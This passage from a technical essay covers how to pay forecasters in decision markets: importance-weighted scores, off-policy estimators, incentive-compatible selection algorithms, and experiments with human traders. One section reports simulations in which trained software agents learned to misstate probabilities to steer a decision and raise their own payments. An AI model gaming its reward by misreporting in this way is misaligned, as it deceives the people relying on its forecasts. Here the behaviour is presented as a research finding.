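and that self-normalization behaves in large samples like a baseline equal to the value of the target policy. The best baseline is therefore at least as accurate once there are enough records. In the solar and wind example, with each action given a target probability of 1/2, β* is 0.56 and the value of the target policy is 0.538. On the scale of the table, the variances are 1.030 and 1.034. An analyst would hardly notice the difference, but only the baseline keeps a forecaster honest after a single decision.

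The baseline must not depend on the draw or the outcome. Jeunen and Gupta note that estimating β* from the same records it corrects introduces a bias of order 1/n. An analyst can avoid this by estimating the baseline on one part of the records and applying it to another, but a single decision provides only one record. If the company set the baseline equal to the score it had just observed, the difference would be zero and the weight would have no effect, which again leaves a multiple of the ordinary score. The baseline may, however, depend on the forecaster's report, as it does in the centered payment, if the choice probabilities are exactly right.

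### Doubly robust estimation

The centered payment has the same form as an estimator that Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, applied to off-policy evaluation. They start from two existing approaches. The direct method fits a model of the rewards and uses its predictions in place of the missing results. It has a low variance, but its answers are wrong if the model is. Inverse propensity weighting needs no model but has a high variance. The doubly robust estimator begins with the model's prediction and uses weighting only for the error:

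prediction for the target policy + weight × (observed reward − prediction for the action taken).

The doubly robust estimator is unbiased if either the model or the probabilities are correct. When the probabilities are correct, the model serves only as a baseline. Dudík and colleagues show that plain weighting of an action with probability p adds variance equal to (1 − p)/p times the square of the action's mean reward. The doubly robust estimator replaces the mean reward in this term with the model's error. For solar at a probability of 0.1, the added variance is 9 × (5/9)² ≈ 2.8 without a model and 9 × 0.1² = 0.09 with a model that is off by 0.1.

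One experiment compared plain weighting, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator on nine public classification datasets with between 214 and 20,000 examples. A classifier assigns each example to a category, so the category can be treated as an action and the classifier as a policy. The experiment revealed the result for one randomly chosen category per example, estimated the classifier's error rate from those results, and compared the estimate with the rate on the complete data. The random step was repeated 500 times. Plain weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and the latter had lower variance. The direct method had a much larger bias.

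The company can't use the direct method to pay forecasters. If it scored a forecast against its own model of what solar would have done, a forecaster would score best by reporting that model's prediction instead of their own belief.

Double robustness also means less for a forecaster than it does for an analyst. Suppose the true probability of solar is half the one the company divides by. The plain weighted score still rewards honesty in that case, but with the centered score, the expected payment for the solar row becomes

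Σp² + ½(2Σpq − 2Σp²) = Σpq,

where p is the report and q the belief. This is the linear score, which rewards exaggeration. An expert who believes solar has a 1/3 chance of a profit would do best to claim that a loss is certain. The honest expert's expected payment is the same as it would have been with the right probability, which is what double robustness promises. But the error has made a different report more profitable. A smaller error does less damage: if the true probability is 90% of the stated one, the best report is about 0.31 instead of 0.33.

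The company can avoid this by fixing the baseline before it hears the forecast. With two outcomes, an honest forecast has an expected quadratic score between 1/2 and 1, so 1/2 is a reasonable baseline for every row. In the example, this gives a variance of 1.06, close to the minimum of 1.03. If the company then misstates a probability by a constant factor, the forecaster still does best by reporting honestly, as with the plain weighted score.

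### Scoring one forecast on several decisions

If a company scores the same table on several decisions, it can combine their probabilities. Suppose it chooses between solar and wind for a pilot site by tossing a fair coin, and for the main site by the 90% rule. If wind looks better, solar has a probability of 0.5 at the pilot site and 0.1 at the main site. The company can divide solar's score by the average, 0.3, at both. The expected total for the solar row is its mean score multiplied by

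0.5/0.3 + 0.1/0.3 = 2,

exactly as if the company had weighted each site separately. The largest weight falls from 10 to 3.3. If a lie makes solar look better, its probabilities become 0.5 and 0.9 and the average becomes 0.7, but the multiplier is still 2. Honesty therefore remains best, as long as the company sets both sets of probabilities before it sees any outcome and solar has the same prospects at both sites.

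Statisticians call this balanced weighting and use it when records come from several logging policies. An alternative, which gives more weight to the policies whose records produce less variable estimates, is sometimes more accurate. Huh and Seo (2026), in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive the unbiased combination with the lowest variance in a class that includes both methods. It adds a correction with a mean of zero, built from the logging policies' probabilities, to the balanced estimate, and it doesn't need a model of the rewards. In their experiments on benchmark data, it generally improved on the older methods.

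Boeken and colleagues avoid weights altogether by estimating the forecast's error directly. If the company has taken an action k times and made a profit in a share s of them, its estimate of the squared error of a forecast f is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(k − 1).

The second term removes the part of the gap that is due to chance, so the estimate averages to the true squared error, which is zero for a correct forecast. A forecaster who pays this amount as a penalty therefore expects to pay nothing if the report is honest, and something for any error that the company has a chance of testing. The method doesn't require knowing the choice probabilities, but it needs at least two observations of an action. Each action also counts in proportion to how often the company takes it. Payments stay small because this weighting gives the forecaster little incentive to be accurate about rare actions. If wind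 has a 1% chance, reporting 0.3 instead of 0.4 costs only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 on average.

### Limits on accuracy

Li and colleagues prove that no estimator, however clever, can guarantee a mean squared error below a certain level. One part of their bound comes from actions that never appear in the records. If solar has a probability of 0.001, there is a 37% chance that the company won't take it once in 1,000 decisions. An analyst who wants the average of solar's and wind's chances of a profit then has to guess about solar. By their formula, the worst-case mean squared error is at least

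¼ × (½)² × 0.37 ≈ 0.023,

which corresponds to a typical error of 15 percentage points. The other part of the bound is V₁/4n, and as the number of records grows, the floor rises to V₁/n. Plain weighting has an error of (V₁ + V₂)/n, which can be many times larger. Averaging the results for each action separately reaches the floor in the long run, but when there are many actions it can do much worse than the best method at moderate sample sizes.

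These results assume that the analyst can average over repetitions of the same decision. In medicine, for instance, no two patients are exactly alike. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, prove a higher lower bound for cases where circumstances never repeat and the analyst has no reliable model of the rewards. Their bound contains the size of the rewards as well as their variance. Plain weighting and the doubly robust estimator both come within a constant factor of it, so in the worst case no method can be much better. (The constant is large: the bound has 700 in the denominator.)

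In practice, rewards are seldom as unpredictable as in the worst case. Wang and colleagues propose an estimator called SWITCH, which uses a model of the rewards where the weights would be large and uses weighting elsewhere. On a varied collection of datasets, it often outperformed earlier methods by orders of magnitude. But it does so by ignoring the observed results of rare actions, so a forecaster paid this way would have no reason to be honest about those actions, just as if the company had ruled them out.

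### Recent evidence on rare actions

Recent studies confirm that rare actions remain hard to evaluate. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) notes that most standard estimators of a treatment's effect become rapidly more variable as the probability of treatment approaches 0 or 1. According to *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap* (2026), inverse weighting also tends to have more bias in finite samples and unreliable confidence intervals when some people had little chance of receiving one of the treatments. A common response is to give these people less weight, but this estimates the effect for a different population. The 2026 paper instead uses a polynomial to extrapolate from people whose chances of treatment were less extreme, which improved accuracy and the confidence intervals in simulations.

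Actions with a probability of zero cause even worse problems. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) warns of substantial bias when the logging policy never takes some actions, which is common when there are many to choose from. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) observes that existing methods can't evaluate new actions or choose between them, because the records contain no rewards for them. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) says that existing estimators "fail drastically" when the logging policy is deterministic. Its method uses randomness in which items users click on in place of randomness in the choice of ranking.

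Self-normalization gives mixed results even on fixed data. In experiments in the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), it reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, made no real difference in others, and sometimes slightly increased the error. Another thesis, *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), compares it with the best single baseline across different numbers of actions and qualities of logging policy. Self-normalization sometimes had the lower variance with fewer than 1,000 records, but the baseline had the lowest variance with more than 1,000.

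*Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) gives an example in which plain weighting and self-normalization err in opposite directions. It estimates the value of the last round's policy, for which the reference figure is 1.981, using records from a teaching system that assigned harder exercises as the rounds went on. Plain weighting underestimated the value. The final policy rarely assigned the easy exercises of the early rounds, so those records had small weights, but plain weighting still divided by the total number of records. Self-normalization overestimated the value because it concentrated on the late rounds, when rewards were high.

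All of these methods use records that already exist. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to choose the probabilities beforehand, and reports that this choice has a "dramatic effect" on bias and variance in finite samples. A company that pays forecasters also sets its own probabilities, but those that minimize the variance of payments don't lead to the best decisions. With centered payments, V₁ is lowest when each action's probability is proportional to the standard deviation of its score. In the solar and wind example, this would reduce the variance from 1.03 to 0.26, but the company would choose solar, the worse investment, 62% of the time.

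## Simulations and learning over repeated decisions

Someone who pays for forecasts that a government acts on may have to estimate the government's choice probabilities from its decisions. The government must then face the same choice several times with the same forecast, so that the payer can count how often it takes each action.

### Scores with estimated probabilities

Boeken and colleagues simulated this case with the decision rule from their example of exploration with undivided scores, in which an event has a 1/2 chance under a hard action and a 1/4 chance under an easy one. They compared the correct forecast, 0.5 and 0.25, with one that was 0.2 too high for both actions, 0.7 and 0.45. After either forecast, the rule takes the hard action with probability 5/6 and the easy one with probability 1/6. They scored each forecast on 2 to 10, 21 or 46 decisions, dividing by the observed frequency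 of each action instead of its true probability, and repeated this on many simulated datasets. The estimated scores were biased in small samples, but the bias shrank with more decisions.

The bias comes from actions that the government never takes. Dividing by the observed frequency amounts to averaging the score for each action separately and adding the averages, so these actions add nothing to the total. Boeken and colleagues plotted medians, but a risk-neutral forecaster cares about means, which follow from their formula. The table gives the mean penalty for each forecast, measured by squared error, so lower is better. The last column adds a forecast that they left out of the simulation, a false report of 0.4 for both actions that makes the government more likely to take the easy action.

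| Decisions scored | Chance that the 1/6 action never occurs | 0.5 and 0.25 (correct) | 0.7 and 0.45 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 0.300 | 0.351 | 0.284 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.365 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.407 | 0.481 | 0.428 |
| 46 | 0.02% | 0.437 | 0.517 | 0.470 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.438 | 0.518 | 0.470 |

The correct forecast always does better than the incorrect one in the simulation, but this is an easy test because the incorrect forecast doesn't change which action the government is likely to take. The report of 0.4 does change it, and does better than honest reporting when there are four decisions or fewer. With five or more, honest reporting is best. If the less likely action had only a 1% chance of being chosen, it would take about 80 decisions for honest reporting to be best.

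If the number of decisions is fixed in advance, no estimate of the weights can be unbiased for every possible choice probability. A fixed number of draws has finitely many possible outcomes, so any estimate has a largest value, which its average can't exceed. But the correct weight grows without limit as the choice probability shrinks.

A payer who doesn't know the probability of each action can estimate the right weight by waiting. After scoring a decision, the payer counts how many further decisions it takes for the same action to come up again, then multiplies the ordinary score by that count. For an action with a 10% chance, the count averages ten, which is the right weight. This works if the later draws are independent and use the same probabilities. With two actions, the wait averages only two decisions, because the actions that take long to recur are rarely chosen. But the payments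 vary even more than when the probabilities are known.

### Estimating the error of a forecast

The simulation also covered Boeken and colleagues' alternative to the weights, which directly estimates the forecast's squared error, called the divergence by statisticians. The divergence leaves out the unpredictability of the event, which ordinary scores include and which makes easy questions attractive to forecasters. The estimate is the squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, minus an allowance for chance variation.

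Suppose an event has a 1/2 chance and the payer observes it twice. Half the time the two outcomes agree, so the observed frequency is 0 or 1 and a forecast of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.25. The other half of the time they differ, so the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency is zero, and the allowance makes the penalty −0.25. The average penalty is zero, as it should be for a correct forecast. For a forecast of 0.7, the average is 0.04, the square of its 0.2 error.

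The simulation confirmed that this estimate is unbiased. The allowance matters a good deal in small samples, because without it the correct forecast would receive an average penalty of about 0.041 after ten decisions, roughly the true divergence of the forecast that is wrong by 0.2.

Each action must be observed at least twice, and even with ten decisions there is a 32% chance that the less likely action occurs exactly once. The payer can leave out an action that occurs only once. An honest forecaster who knows the true chances expects a penalty of zero whichever actions are counted, and no other report can lower that expectation. Boeken and colleagues also give an estimator for numerical outcomes such as temperatures, which also needs at least two observations because it uses the distances between them.

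The divergence has an advantage when the decision maker never explores. In the example, reporting 0.4 for both actions then makes the easy action certain and brings a penalty of 0.15² = 0.0225, while honest reporting brings none. The weighted score would have rewarded this lie. But the penalty still doesn't depend on claims about the action not taken. A forecaster who is right about the hard action can report 0.9 for the easy one without penalty, since the decision maker still takes the hard action.

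Boeken and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows the true chances, which is a less obvious limitation. Suppose a company builds at many similar sites under the 90% rule. An expert is sure that solar has a 1/3 chance of a profit, but thinks wind's chance is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. The honest forecast for wind is 0.4, and its expected squared error is 0.04 whichever figure is right. Wind is then the likely choice, so the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036. If the expert reports 0.33 instead, solar becomes the likely choice, and the expected penalty falls to 0.1 × 0.0449 ≈ 0.0045. This steers the company toward the option the expert knows more about. Dividing each action's estimate by its choice probability would make honesty best again, at 0.040 against 0.045, but the payer would then have to know the probabilities after all.

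### Training agents with a decision market

Repeated decisions also allow forecasters to learn from their payments. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used a decision market to train software agents. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only the result of that choice. The problem is contextual if the learner receives some information before each choice. Here the information was divided among several agents, each seeking to increase its own payments.

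At each step, the decision maker faced two urns. A good urn contained 2/3 red balls and a bad one 1/3. Each agent privately drew a ball from one of the urns, and the agents took turns revising a public forecast of the chance that each urn was good. The decision maker chose the urn forecast as more likely to be good with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and learned only the chosen urn's type. Each agent then received its logarithmic net score divided by the probability with which that urn had been chosen. The agents learned by slightly varying their reports and moving toward those that had scored higher.

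A correct forecaster doubles the odds that an urn is good after drawing a red ball from it, and halves them after a blue one. The agents worked with the logarithms of the odds, so the correct method was a weighted sum of the balls and the previous forecast. Each agent started with twelve random weights and had to find the right ones. The task was fairly easy because the agents did not have to discover the form of the rule.

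Wang and Pfeiffer ran markets of 3, 5, 9 and 15 agents with one ball each, and compared them with a single agent that saw all the balls. In both arrangements, the forecasts came very close to those of an ideal statistician with all the information. The single agent took longer to bring its mean squared error below 0.005 when it had more balls, while the market's training time showed no relation to the number of agents. The decision maker still chose good urns less often than the ideal statistician would have, which Wang and Pfeiffer attribute to the 10% exploration.

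They also trained agents under a rule that always chose the urn that looked better. In most runs, a single agent learned to forecast honestly even though lying would have earned it more. In others, after drawing a red ball from one urn, it learned to give the other urn too low a chance, which is the same lie the last trader tells about wind. No agent learned this lie after drawing a blue ball. In that case, the lie has to be much larger to change the decision, and a smaller one only reduces what the agent earns, so learning by small adjustments never reaches the larger lie.

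With three agents, the first learned to exaggerate the chances of both urns, and the others corrected its forecasts. The final forecasts were about as accurate as under the 90% rule, but the first agent earned a much larger share of the payments. These results don't show that a deterministic rule is safe, because the agents improved by small steps from random starting points, while a person might be able to work out the best lie directly.

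The favorable results for the weighted score come from simulations with a single level of exploration, 10%. At 1%, the payments would have varied much more, and the agents would presumably have needed much longer to learn. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* removed exploration altogether in a later simulation. As a proxy for the type of the urn, the agents forecast the color of a ball that the decision maker drew privately. After training, the system performed about as well as a statistician with all the agents' information.

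### Choosing among forecasters

Computer scientists have studied a related problem in which the learner chooses a forecaster instead of an action. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) describes an agency that picks one forecaster for each event and pays that forecaster a fixed fee, say $1,000, to research it. The other forecasters are not paid and make no report. A forecaster's only reason to be accurate is the hope of being picked again.

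The usual measure of success is regret, the learner's total expected loss minus the total loss of the best single forecaster in hindsight. If T is the number of rounds and each loss lies between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed T. An algorithm has "no regret" if its regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round approaches zero.

*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that standard algorithms can reward dishonesty even when they measure losses with a proper score. One common method shrinks each forecaster's weight in proportion to their loss, then divides each weight by the total to get selection probabilities. Suppose one forecaster thinks an event has a 1/2 chance and all the others call it impossible. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so the total falls and any weight the first forecaster keeps gives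 them a larger selection probability. That forecaster therefore gains more from being accurate when the event happens, and reports more than 1/2. With three forecasters and a learning rate of 0.5, the best report is about 0.53.

Freeman and colleagues fix this with an update in which a forecaster's next selection probability falls in a straight line as their own loss rises:

new probability = old probability × [1 − η × (own loss − average loss)]

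Here η is the learning rate, and the average weights each forecaster's loss by their selection probability. A forecaster now maximizes their chance of selection by minimizing their expected loss, which under a strictly proper score requires reporting honestly. If the learner hears from all K forecasters in every round, regret over T rounds is at most 2√(T ln K).

If the learner hears only the selected forecaster, it has to estimate the other losses. The version for this case, called WSU-UX, divides the selected forecaster's loss by the probability of selecting them and counts everyone else's as zero. It also picks a forecaster completely at random in a small share of rounds, because otherwise the divided losses could be so large that the update would produce negative probabilities. Its regret is at most

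2(4T)^(2/3) × (K ln K)^(1/3).

Freeman and colleagues tested WSU-UX on forecasts of American football games from a public contest run by the website FiveThirtyEight. A season has 267 games, and 302 people had forecast every game in the first season the researchers used. WSU-UX did only slightly worse than EXP3, a standard algorithm that also divides by selection probabilities but doesn't guarantee honesty. The regret bound is uninformative over a single season, because for five forecasters it is about 419, more than the largest possible regret of 267. The contestants weren't trying to be selected by these algorithms, so the experiment measured regret but didn't test honesty.

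A better analysis couldn't have improved the bound by much, because Mortazavi and colleagues proved that WSU-UX has regret of order T^(2/3) on some sequences of losses, whatever its settings. The best algorithms achieve order √T when forecasters aren't strategic. In the hardest sequences that Mortazavi and colleagues construct, the best forecaster's estimated loss is highly variable much of the time.

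### Algorithms without the weights

*PRODuctive bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) closed this gap for forecasters who care only about the next round. The first of its three algorithms still uses importance weights. It modifies WSU-UX by reducing each loss before dividing it by the forecaster's chance of selection, with a proportionally larger reduction for forecasters who are less likely to be selected. This correction is enough to lower the regret to order √(KT log K).

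The second algorithm, LB-Prod, makes the learning rate for each forecaster proportional to that forecaster's selection probability. The update then multiplies the weighted loss by the probability that it was divided by:

probability × (loss / probability) = loss.

The learner can therefore use the observed loss directly. Suppose one of two forecasters has a selection probability of 0.1, and the learner selects it and observes a loss of 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no added exploration, the weighted update lowers the probability to 0.0775, while LB-Prod lowers it only to 0.0975. In their abstract, Zimmert and Marinov call LB-Prod "(arguably)" free of importance weighting. The qualification is fair because they derive the algorithm from a weighted one in which the weights cancel.

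| Algorithm | Divides losses by | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| WSU-UX | Selection probability | 2(4T)^(2/3) × (K ln K)^(1/3) |
| WSU-UX with reduced losses | Selection probability | Order √(KT log K) |
| LB-Prod | Nothing | Order √(KT log T) |
| TS-Prod | Square root of selection probability | Order √(KT) |

TS-Prod, the third algorithm, also has regret of order log T when each forecaster's losses come from a fixed distribution and one forecaster is clearly best. For five forecasters and a million rounds, the full regret bounds are about 0.10 per round for WSU-UX and 0.024 for LB-Prod.

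This cancellation is harmless for LB-Prod because the learner selects a forecaster before hearing the forecast. The forecaster can't affect the probability of being tested in that round, so that probability acts as a fixed multiplier. In a decision market, the forecast comes first and changes the probabilities, so the weights are still needed. The same cancellation there would bring back the incentive to lie.

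The event is different too. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, uses the example of a weather forecaster invited each day to predict rain. Whether it rains doesn't depend on who was invited or what they said, and the learner always finds out. If the company instead picked one adviser a day and used their table to choose between solar and wind, it would still see the outcome of only one option. The adviser could still profit from steering the choice, so the company would have to divide the adviser's score by the action's choice probability, whichever algorithm it used to pick advisers.

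The incentive to be honest can also be very weak. Suppose the agency's fee is $1,000, there are a million rounds, and five forecasters are equally likely to be selected. With the learning rate that Zimmert and Marinov recommend, a selected forecaster who misstates a probability by 10 percentage points lowers their chance of selection in the next round by about 0.00001, which costs them about a cent. Under WSU-UX, the cost is about a fortieth of a cent.

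Forecasters who expect to take part for years would consider more than the next round. Freeman and colleagues give examples in which such forecasters gain from lying to their algorithms, though only by a negligible amount. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents the first no-regret algorithms that make honesty strictly best for these forecasters. When the learner sees every forecaster's forecast, the algorithm draws one forecaster at random for each past event and gives them a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4. It then selects the forecaster with the fewest points. A lower expected loss on any event reduces a forecaster's chance of a point, which raises their chance of being selected in every later round. The proof assumes that forecasters regard the events as independent.

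When the learner hears only one forecaster at a time, the algorithm sets aside rounds for exploration, and its regret is of order T^(2/3) K^(1/3) log T. Komiyama and colleagues believe that no truthful algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) in this setting, but they have no proof. If they are right, requiring truthfulness makes regret grow faster with T when forecasters plan ahead than when they care only about the next round, a case in which Zimmert and Marinov achieve √T regret.

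## Experiments and trials with human forecasters

A forecaster who could profit by lying may not notice the opportunity, or may prefer to tell the truth anyway. Evidence on how people behave in decision markets comes from an online experiment, a large trial with weighted payouts, and a few small public markets.

### Two urns and four decision rules

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested whether people exploit the rule that voids markets on actions not taken. Each participant saw two urns of 100 balls and knew how many in each were black, either 32 or 68. They traded on the chance of drawing a black ball in two markets, one per urn, that used logarithmic scores. A computer programmed to seek a black ball then chose an urn, paid the trader on that urn's market and voided the other market.

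The participants were 398 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small online tasks. They played eight rounds in about 15 minutes and earned $2.49 on average. To make the opportunity for manipulation easy to find, the researchers turned away nearly half of the applicants for failing a test on the rules, and showed the expected payout in each market on the trading screen. On average, manipulation paid about five times as much as honesty.

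In half of the rounds, the opening prices let a trader profit by manipulating a computer that always chose the higher-priced urn. Suppose urn A has 68 black balls and is correctly priced at 68, while urn B has 32 and is priced at 60. If an honest trader corrects B's price to 32, the computer draws from A and the trader earns nothing for the correction, as in the solar and wind example. A trader who also pushes A's price down to 31 makes the computer draw from B, and so gets paid for correcting B's price.

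The table shows the results for the four decision rules. Each error is the sum across both markets in the tempting rounds, in percentage points, relative to the group where the computer drew from both urns.

| Computer's rule | Participants | Extra pricing error | Worse urn had the higher price | Computer drew from the worse urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both urns | 67 | 0 | 17.4% | n/a |
| Coin toss | 85 | −2.0 | 18.9% | 50% |
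| Higher-priced urn more likely | 134 | +5.8 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Higher-priced urn always | 112 | +5.7 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

A few traders manipulated. To make the worse urn look better while still pricing that urn correctly, a trader had to underprice the better urn by at least 36 points. In rounds where manipulation was tempting, the average error rose by 6 points, which is about what would result if traders underpriced the better urn by that much in one such round out of six. In the other rounds, the rule did not significantly change the errors.

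The prices were also inaccurate where nobody had a reason to lie. In the group where the computer drew from both urns, the two errors added up to about 34 points, even though participants knew the right answers. Teschner and colleagues report that the increases under the last two rules are significant at the 1% level, but their standard errors imply p-values between 0.02 and 0.03.

### Randomization without weights

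Randomizing showed no benefit in the experiment. Traders distorted prices as much when the computer only favored the higher-priced urn as when it always chose that urn, and the random draws led to many more bad decisions. Teschner and colleagues conclude that a deterministic rule is better for the decision maker.

Teschner and colleagues did not test the weighted score, however. They write that a probabilistic rule should by itself remove the incentive to manipulate, and they don't describe dividing payouts by the choice probability. Without that division, forecasters can still profit from small lies even when the computer sometimes chooses at random.

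The result is still somewhat unfavorable to the theory, because exploration should at least have discouraged large lies. The error rates in the table suggest that the computer drew from the higher-priced urn about two thirds of the time. In the example above, correcting B is worth 0.16 points of logarithmic score if the computer draws from B, and putting A at 31 costs 0.29 points if it draws from A. An honest trader expects

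1/3 × 0.16 ≈ 0.05.

Even if the lie raised B's chance from 1/3 to 2/3, the liar would expect only

2/3 × 0.16 − 1/3 × 0.29 ≈ 0.01.

Participants may not have worked this out. Teschner and colleagues say that participants did not know the risk of the computer choosing the other urn.

The heavy exploration also makes randomizing look worse than it has to be. Suppose a weighted score eliminated all manipulation, so that the worse urn had the higher price only 18.9% of the time, as in the coin-toss group. If the computer drew from the lower-priced urn with probability ε, it would choose the worse urn with probability

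0.189 × (1 − ε) + 0.811 × ε.

This is below the deterministic rule's 21.8% if ε is less than about 5%. The computer would then have to multiply some payouts by more than 20, and nobody knows how the participants would have responded.

### Adding a second trader

In a second experiment, Teschner and colleagues put traders in pairs and gave them two minutes for most rounds. A trader could still lie in the last seconds, too late for the other to respond. They compared only the coin toss, with 92 participants, and the deterministic rule of always taking the higher-priced urn, with 94. In the tempting rounds, the total error was 0.6 points lower under the deterministic rule, and they conclude that a second trader eliminates manipulation.

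There is too little data to support this. The standard error was 5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 points less error to 9 points more, which includes the 6-point increase from the first experiment. The researchers also left out the partly random rule, so they have no evidence on whether exploration helps or hurts with two traders.

Traders with more practice may behave differently. Teschner and colleagues mention the American Civics Exchange, a market on political events that awarded prizes based on prices at a monthly deadline. Its markets weren't used to make decisions, but its traders saw the advantage of moving last and moved the prices just before the first deadline. The exchange then switched to a random closing time.

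### A decision market with weighted payouts

A much larger trial did divide payouts by the choice probability. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used a market to decide which published experiments to repeat. They collected 41 social science experiments that used Mechanical Turk and were published in *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018. Researchers who had a doctorate or were studying for one bet on whether a repetition would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

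The market ran for two weeks in November 2021. Each trader received 100 tokens, worth $50, and 162 people made 4,412 trades. The traders knew that the organizers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the remaining 17. Once the market closed, 24 studies had a choice probability of 1 and the other 17 had 2/17, or about 12%. The rule had full support because every study could be chosen, whatever its price.

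A correct share in one of the top or bottom studies paid 1 token. A correct share in one of the two random studies paid 17/2 = 8.5 tokens, and shares in unselected studies paid nothing. These are the payouts that Wang and Pfeiffer's theorem requires. The rule chose 26 actions instead of one, but the division works in the same way. If a trader thinks a study in the middle group has a 60% chance of replicating, a share is worth

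2/17 × 0.6 × 8.5 = 0.60 tokens,

the same as in a study that the organizers are certain to repeat. The trader does face more risk, because 15 times out of 17 the share is worthless whatever the truth about the study.

| Group | Average final price | Successful replications |
|---|---|---|
| 12 highest prices | 87% | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| 12 lowest prices | 30% | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| 2 random studies | about 63% | 0 of 2 |
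| All 26 | 58.5% | 14 of 26 (54%) |

The correlation between price and replication was 0.505, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.71. The organizers had expected about 0.67. The p-value was 0.008, above the 0.005 threshold they had set in advance, so they call the result only suggestive. Earlier prediction markets on replications, where every study was certain to be repeated, had correlations of 0.30, 0.42 and 0.84.

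The estimated success rate can depend heavily on a few rare draws, in this case the two randomly selected studies, which each have a weight of 8.5. Neither replicated, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for all 41 studies is 14/41, or 34%. If one had replicated, the estimate would have been 55%, and if both had, 76%.

### Feasibility and honesty

Holzmeister and colleagues showed that a decision market with weighted payouts can work in practice. A large group of traders accepted the rules, the organizers carried out the random draw, and the prices separated stronger findings from weaker ones. But exploration was easy in this case, because repeating a study of middling interest costs some money and does no other harm, and the largest weight was only 8.5.

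The trial can't show that the weights made anyone more honest. It had no comparison group with unweighted payouts, and nobody knows what the traders really believed. Before trading, they gave their estimates in an unpaid survey. The average estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the final prices, but honest traders might have produced the same agreement without weights.

The survey also predicted the replications almost as well as the market did, with a correlation of 0.476. The market had a smaller average absolute error, 0.353 against 0.421. But for a yes-or-no outcome, absolute error is a form of the linear score, which favors exaggerated forecasts. On squared error, a proper measure, the market's lead was small and not statistically significant, at 0.188 against 0.202. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that a simple poll may be a cheaper way to choose studies.

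### The coin market

The blogger Dynomight argued that conditional prices don't measure the effects of decisions, and proposed a thought experiment with two coins. In 2025, Bolton Bailey turned it into a real public market on Manifold, where people bet with play money, and the result showed that prices can mislead even when nobody lies.

*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from Manifold's newsletter, describes an experiment in which traders bet on whether each of two coins would land heads. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59% chance of being a coin that always landed heads and a 41% chance of being one that always landed tails. A day before trading closed, the organizer would reveal which kind coin B was. He would then flip the coin with the higher price and cancel all bets on the other. The article reports that coin B's price quickly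 rose to 90%, even though everyone knew that its chance of heads was 59%.

The traders were pricing the bet correctly. If B turned out to be the heads coin, its price would rise and the organizer would flip it. If it turned out to be the tails coin, he would flip A and refund the bets on B. Let α be the chance that the market ends up choosing the wrong coin after the announcement. A bet on B is then worth

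0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α].

A price of 90% corresponds to an α of about 14%. This distortion persists under competition, unlike the lie in the urn experiment, because anyone who bets B down toward 59% expects to lose.

In his reply, Hanson accepts that the price was badly biased and attributes this to decision selection bias. By the time this market closed, the news was out and the prices were accurate, so the decision was sound.

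Dynomight then described a version where the bias lasts until the decision. Each day, the organizer has a 1 in 30 chance of deciding at once and a 1 in 30 chance of revealing what coin B is, so either event is equally likely to come first. If the decision comes first and B has the higher price, he flips B, which has a 59% chance of heads. If the reveal comes first, he flips B only if it is the heads coin. A bet on B counts with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.59 = 0.795 and wins with probability 0.59, so it is worth 0.59/0.795, or about 74%. The organizer may then choose B even though A is slightly better.

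Hanson proposes holding a new market just before each possible decision, with three options: coin A, coin B, or waiting. He also notes that prices conditional on a random decision would be unbiased. Randomizing would not be enough if voided bets were still refunded. If the organizer flipped the lower-priced coin 10% of the time, α would be 0.1 and a bet on B would be worth 93%. If payouts were instead divided by the choice probability, with no refunds, the same bet would be worth 59%. Bailey's market used neither remedy.

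### Other public trials

A later trial on Manifold used a market to play rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles. In each round, the market played the move with the highest price and voided the bets on the other two. It won the best-of-seven match 4–3, but a player choosing moves at random would win such a match half the time.

One small trial committed to a random choice. In *Please bet on my quantified self decision markets*, the LessWrong user niplav opened markets on possible self-experiments, such as taking vitamin D to improve meditation or using a timer to work more productively. niplav listed 14 experiments and planned to run the one that looked best and another chosen at random, voiding the markets for the rest. If the random one was drawn from the other 13, each of those had a 1 in 13 chance, so an importance-weighted market would have paid 13 times as much on the one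 drawn. niplav did not describe adjusting payouts this way.

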